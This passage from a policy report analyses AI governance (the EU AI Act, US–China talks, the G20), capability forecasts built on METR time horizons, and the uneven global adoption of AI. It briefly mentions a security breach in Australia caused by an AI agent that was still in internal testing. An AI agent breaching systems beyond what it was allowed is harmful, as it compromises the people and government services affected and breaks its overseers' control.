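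| Use | Set rules for hospitals, banks and agencies, and secure public systems | Every government, within the limits of its staff and money |

A typical importing country has only the last two levers, and neither gives it any control over an agent that a foreign company is still training or testing. In the Australian case, better security for the portal was the only lever on that list that could have prevented the breach from within the country. To gain a lever at the training stage, Australia is now encouraging companies to train models there, which it thinks would give it more "access and influence".

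### The EU and a small importing country

The EU has shown how a large market can gain power over companies based elsewhere. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

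Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion by the Panel's July figures, and 3% of that is about $1.4 billion. Suppose the EU accounted for a fifth of the company's sales, or $9.4 billion. The largest possible fine would be 15% of a year's European revenue, and the company would almost certainly stay and comply. A small country that accounted for 0.1% of sales would bring in $47 million a year. If it passed the same law, the largest fine would be 30 times what the company earned there, and the company could simply leave. (Both shares are invented.)

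The small country may still benefit from the EU's law if a company makes the same safety improvements everywhere. But the country can't require the Commission to share confidential findings or to test a model in local languages. It could gain some leverage by negotiating with its neighbours as a group, or by making access to test results a condition of government contracts.

The EU's powers also have gaps. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. A breach by an internal agent, like the one in Australia, might therefore fall outside some of the Act's duties, even in a country with the strongest rules on general-purpose models.

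### Competing priorities

The World Bank in effect advises putting wider access first. Its best reason is that useful tools already exist, and people without electricity, an internet connection or basic skills miss out on the benefits every year. But a country that only extends access will depend more on systems it can't check.

The Panel puts more emphasis on the capacity to test and adapt models and to shape the rules. This capacity is useful whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, and it helps governments decide which systems are worth buying. But it requires skilled people, and a poor country that hires ten good engineers to test models may be taking them from the firms and hospitals that would have adapted those models to local needs.

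Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter argue for slowing the development of the strongest systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, who goes further and wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best argument for slowing down is that it would give laws and tests time to catch up. If a law takes two years and task lengths double every four months, models will handle tasks 64 times as long by the time it takes effect. If task lengths doubled every eight months instead, models would handle tasks eight times as long. But a company or country that slows down alone may just fall behind.

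The Trump administration opposes general limits on AI. VOA reports that Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation", though he also thinks the technology has "some bad elements" and requires care. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives the stronger reason, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. His argument depends on the lead lasting and on American models being safe enough themselves, and the breach in Australia is evidence against the second assumption. The administration has also imposed restrictions itself, including the June order and export controls on chips, so it objects less to government control than to general rules for American companies.

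Governments that import AI also have to choose between national control and a range of suppliers. The Panel finds that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for "autonomy, leverage and national security", since a foreign supplier can cut off access. Renting from several suppliers costs far less and lets a government switch when prices rise. But if all the suppliers are American, one US government order could affect them all. Keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve for essential services would protect against that and cost much less than building a national model. The Panel suggests that countries may need to form coalitions to develop AI at all, because so few can pay for the data, computing and energy alone.

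### Where the priorities conflict

Staged release creates a tension between safety and equal access, because the company and its government choose who gets extra time to repair software. While only American organisations had regained access to Claude Mythos 5, a foreign ministry of health had less time to prepare for the same future attackers.

The conflict is smaller for widely used software. If an American company finds a flaw in a common web browser, the repair protects users in any country who install the update. Nobody outside is likely to look for flaws in a portal that one government built for itself, so the government needs access to a strong model or help from someone who has it.

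Australian officials disagree somewhat on how much government agencies need advanced AI for security. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports official advice that agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should first fix ordinary weaknesses they have long neglected. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants the government to be able to use AI to find vulnerabilities before others do. In October several government websites had to go offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

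The advice is probably right about where most agencies should start, especially in poorer countries where basic security is weaker. It is a less convincing reason to leave those countries out of early access, because good basic security limits the damage from an unknown flaw but doesn't find the flaw.

Slowing progress at the frontier would conflict with wider access less directly. Cheap tools follow the frontier by a year or two, so slower progress now would make them less capable later than they would otherwise be. A slowdown would also give developers of open-weight models time to catch up. If the best closed models stopped improving and open-weight models kept their pace, the gap between them would close in about four months. Poorer countries would then have access to models as capable as the best closed ones, but so would criminals, and the United States would lose the lead that Bessent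 considers its best defence.

Stricter inspection can also reduce access. Computertrends reports that Australia's plans include compulsory assessment of open-weight models. A company that sells a closed model can recover the cost of an assessment from its customers, but a developer that gives its model away may decide that a small market isn't worth the expense. People there could still download the model from elsewhere.

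### What the summits and talks have produced

The main international meetings of 2026 have produced forums and promises but no binding limits on frontier models. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, ended with a voluntary declaration, much of which was about spreading AI's benefits.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July to discuss the Panel's findings. At the launch of the Panel's report a few days earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. But the dialogue could not make rules. Its main achievement is giving countries outside the older initiatives a regular place to discuss AI. A second round is due in New York in 2027.

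The United States and China have moved further, but only on matters between themselves. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to alert each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports. Bessent said before that meeting that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

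After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi did call for AI to remain under human control. That principle is broad, and neither government has explained how the other could check whether it is being followed.

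An incident channel could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate attack. It would not have helped Australia, which is outside the agreement. It also does not replace a duty on companies to report incidents, because a government can pass on only what it knows.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The G20 includes 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States holds the presidency and has narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy and technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, which predicts that India will speak up for developing countries. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the United States has not invited the head of the World Bank, the institution that argues most clearly for wider access.

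The United States plans to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to secure a global AI agreement, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any agreement that needs a new body to enforce it.

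## What the pattern means for forecasting

Forecasts about AI often confuse when an AI system will be able to do a task with when people will routinely use AI to do it. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether he was right depends on whose code one counts. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, which is close to the share he predicted but later than he predicted it. However, Anthropic is an unusually favourable place for AI use, and nobody has measured the share for most countries.

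AI progress and AI use need separate forecasts because the countries that build the best systems are not always the ones that use them most. By Microsoft's measure, 43.7% of working-age people in the United Kingdom used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* quotes the company's conclusion that "frontier capability does not automatically produce broad diffusion".

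### From 16 hours to a working month

The usual way to forecast ability is to extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the time needed to get there is

time = doubling time × log₂(167/16).

The logarithm is about 3.4, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. The table gives the result for three doubling times, then for the two ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

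| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 89 days | 3.4 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 3.4 | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours | 207 days | 3.4 | 23 months | February 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 4 months | 4.3 | 17 months | August 2027 |
| 55 hours | 4 months | 1.6 | 6 months | September 2026 |

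The 89-day doubling time is METR's estimate for the period since 2024, and the 207-day doubling time is close to the seven months in its first paper. The choice between them moves the forecast date by 13 months, and uncertainty about the starting point moves it by almost as much.

An error in the human times would matter less. Even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated is only 1.2 doublings, or just under five months at one doubling every four months.

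The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend continues, the panel expects agents to soon complete tasks that take programmers "days or weeks". Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour work week takes 1.3 doublings, so at that rate agents would complete week-long tasks between August and December 2026.

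### Assumptions that could fail

The calculation assumes a steady pace. METR's investigators at Anthropic saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the work and had little confidence in this conclusion.

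Moderate changes in pace make little difference over so few doublings. The 13.5 months would shrink to about 12 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and grow to about 17 if each took 20% more.

A less secure assumption is that difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way for tasks much longer than any in the test. Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't do so even within METR's suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A working month is more than five times as long as the longest task.

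A month-long task might be harder for AI than the trend suggests, because goals change and other people have to agree to decisions. It might also be easier if someone can divide it into short pieces and check each one. The Bun port, for example, would surely have taken a programmer far more than a month. AI will probably become able to do different month-long tasks at different times.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that test tasks resemble real work. OpenAI's success rates on tasks from its own researchers imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 15 minutes in autumn 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take another 6.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take about 25 months, until late 2028. At the pace in OpenAI's data, where the horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes in seven months, it would take until spring 2029.

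At an 80% success rate, the time horizon in the same data rises from about 13 to 16 minutes, and at that pace it would take well over a decade to reach a working month. Two rough data points are far too few to support a forecast that long, but they show that the choice of tasks and success rate can matter more than whether the doubling time is four or seven months. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, so the gap between them widened.

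### How use spreads

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. At first there are few users for others to learn from, so use grows slowly. It grows fastest when about half the population uses the technology, then slows again because few non-users remain. The simplest version is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))),

where p is the share of people who use the technology at time t, m is the date when half of them do, and k sets the speed.

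On this curve, the *log-odds* of a share p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount every year. A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, and a share of 20%, or odds of one to four, has log-odds of −1.39. If two regions follow the same curve with a delay between them, the difference in their log-odds stays constant, even while the gap in percentage points changes.

Microsoft's figures give these values:

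| | Global North | Global South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, first half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Share, April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |
| Log-odds, first half of 2025 | −1.21 | −1.89 | 0.68 |
| Log-odds, April to June 2026 | −0.91 | −1.64 | 0.74 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.31 | 0.25 | |

The South has to gain 0.74 to reach the North's present level. It gained 0.25 in about a year, and at that pace it would get there in roughly three years.

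If the delay never changes, the gap in percentage points will still widen until around 2031, when 59% of people in the North and 41% in the South use AI. It will then narrow. The South will be at about 66% when the North reaches 80%, and at about 90% when the North reaches 95%.

### Why the three years are fragile

Chinese services that Microsoft doesn't count could change the estimate a great deal. The technology blog AIport reports that one of them, ByteDance's Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users, equivalent to about a tenth of China's working-age population. If the true share in China were ten percentage points higher than Microsoft's figure, the South's share would rise to about 18.5%. The lag would then fall to about 2.6 years if the undercount was just as large in early 2025, or to about 1.4 years if it developed entirely since then, because use in the South would have grown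 faster than it appears.

When Microsoft starts counting these services, that change alone could determine whether a forecast of the South's share for late 2026 is correct.

AIport also criticises Microsoft for mixing the global average into its estimates for countries where few people share their data, because this flattens regional differences. The criticism is fair, and it suggests the estimated lag could be too short. AIport adds that the method undercounts use, but this is true only for countries above the average, since mixing in the average raises the estimates for countries below it.

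The speed has not been constant either. If the log-odds of use in the North had always risen by 0.31 a year, 10% of its working-age people would have been using generative AI in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Use must have grown much faster at the start and slowed since. Growth could slow again, or speed up if agents attract people who had no use for a chatbot.

The curve also assumes that everyone eventually uses AI. If use leveled off at 60% of people in both the North and the South, the lag would hardly change, but it would change if the two leveled off at different percentages. Fewer than half of the people in the South have electricity, internet access and basic digital skills. If that doesn't change, use in the South could level off well below use in the North.

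The average for the whole South is a poor forecast for any one country in it. Colombia's rate of AI use is 25.9%, according to Blu Radio's report of Microsoft's figures, which puts it only about half a year behind the North's average. A country with the 8.7% rate that Misra and colleagues reported for Nigeria in 2025 would have been about four and a half years behind at the South's pace of growth.

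### Firms adopt slowly too

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share also rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, but the Bureau asked a narrower question then, so the two rises don't form one series.

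The share of American firms using AI has recently risen by about 0.38 a year in log-odds, slightly faster than the share of people using it in the Global North. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2029. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold by then. These trends may not last, but they suggest that AI's abilities could grow much faster than its use, even in the country with the leading AI companies.

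The survey counts a two-person shop and a bank as one firm each, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher than the share of firms that use it. Larger firms are also much more likely to use AI in other rich countries. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of those with at least 250.

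The OECD projects that this divide will persist to 2030, when the rate of AI use among large firms could be nearly 80% higher than the average. That ratio of nearly 1.8 would be smaller than today's 2.6 (52% against 20%). But if 90% of large firms used AI by then, the average would be about 50%, and the gap would have grown from 32 to 40 percentage points. Firms of different sizes can therefore show the same pattern as rich and poor countries.

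Some people may never need generative AI in its present form. In the OECD figures, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used it in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Of the older group, 43% saw no need for it, while only 12% cited a lack of skills. Training courses probably wouldn't persuade those who see no need, though better models might.

### How past forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of test results have mostly been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend would have given slightly under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much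 too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

She may have judged her forecast too harshly. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, covers her whole range of 15 to 40 hours. The older suite was supposed to score her forecast, but it can't show whether 24 hours was too low.

Researchers more clearly underestimated how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that Astra, released in September 2026, is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model is close to the maximum on their tasks, but even the lower end of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

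Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up research at AI companies. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, though its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The estimate's uncertainty range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt's upper figure could still be right.

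*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. So far it has underestimated progress on one measure and overestimated it on another. Thezvi puts METR's acceleration figure several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that its forecast for task length is far above what OpenAI's agents manage on real research work. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict how fast models improve but still misjudge how soon they can do a researcher's job.

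Forecasts are probably too low less often than these examples suggest. People tend to write about the predictions that turned out too low, and test scores are much easier to check than claims about ordinary work.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts of the most advanced systems now differ by more than twenty years, partly because they describe different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or central date |
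|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, four-month doubling | Half of month-long test tasks succeed | Spring 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of language, mathematics and game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047 |
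| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Its dates are from July 2026, and each question had about 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its panel in April and May. "Superforecasters" are people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The survey's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation, so one profession where AI lags could delay the date by years. The survey's dates also apply only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

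The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the fastest. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but not to replace them with METR's trend, because professionals do a lot of work that no benchmark measures.

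None of the five dates says when most people or firms will use such systems, let alone in which countries.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adopting AI will take longer than developing it. They consider AI a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are, important but slow to take effect. They expect its effects to take decades because inventing a method, building products on it and reorganising work around those products each take time. Hospitals and banks can't safely adopt AI in a hurry, and many lessons come only from using a system in practice.

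*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that people already use chatbots for professional work without waiting for their institutions, and that AI could transform AI research inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adapted. If so, slow adoption elsewhere would not slow AI development.

The speed of early use supports the critics, but it is weak evidence of how long it takes to reorganise a hospital. The UN Panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while electricity took decades to reach most households and the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. ChatGPT was easy to try and could spread so quickly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections.

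The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. Even if the staff's individual speedup was only half what they estimated, most of it did not translate into faster progress for the company. This is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it occurred in a company with strong incentives and the skills to remove it. But making two years' progress in one is also hard to reconcile with their view of AI as a normal technology.

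The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI can take over the work of adopting it. An agent that writes its own tests, connects itself to old software and trains the staff would remove many of the delays in a rich country's offices. It could do much less about power cuts, a lack of phones or customers who can't pay, so the case for slow diffusion is stronger for poorer countries, even if the critics are right about Silicon Valley.

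### How uneven use distorts forecasts

Most of the evidence behind these forecasts comes from a small part of the world. The Census survey covers American firms, the OECD's figures cover its mostly rich members, and the best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from one company in San Francisco. The tests are mostly in English. Forecasts that use an English score to predict when a system will be good enough for work in Amharic will usually be too early.

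Using American data for the whole world can also produce wrong estimates of how many people use AI. The American AI user share is 33.0%, about 1.8 times the world's 18.8%. Applying the American share to the world's 5.3 billion working-age people would overestimate the number of users by about 750 million, compared with Microsoft's measure.

Revenue is an even narrower basis for forecasting. In an invented example, 100 million people in rich countries pay $20 a month for AI, while 400 million people elsewhere use free versions. If half of the subscribers move to a $100 plan, monthly revenue triples from $2 billion to $6 billion, although nobody new has started using AI. Revenue helps predict how much companies can spend on the next models, but it is little help in predicting how many countries will use them.

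People in different countries also use AI for different things, which matters for predicting where it will have its first effects. Blu Radio reports that, in Microsoft's analysis of Copilot conversations, requests for help with schoolwork were 32.3% above the world average in the Global South. Writing and programming were 22.4% more prominent there than in richer economies, while people in the North more often asked for advice or looked for products to buy. In Colombia, AI could easily change schools before it changes online shopping, though someone who knew only American usage might expect the reverse.

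A forecast is more useful when it names the task, the success rate, the users and the place. For example, the fifteen programmers who maintain mobile-money software might want an agent that can complete about half of the tasks that would take them a month. METR's trend gives spring 2027 for test tasks, while OpenAI's data on real work suggest late 2028 to spring 2029. If the firm then has to wait a year or two for the price to fall, the date becomes late 2029 to early 2031. (Adding the South's three-year lag would count some of the same delays twice, because that lag already reflects prices and skills.) A researcher in San Francisco and the firm's manager could therefore give dates three years apart and both be right.
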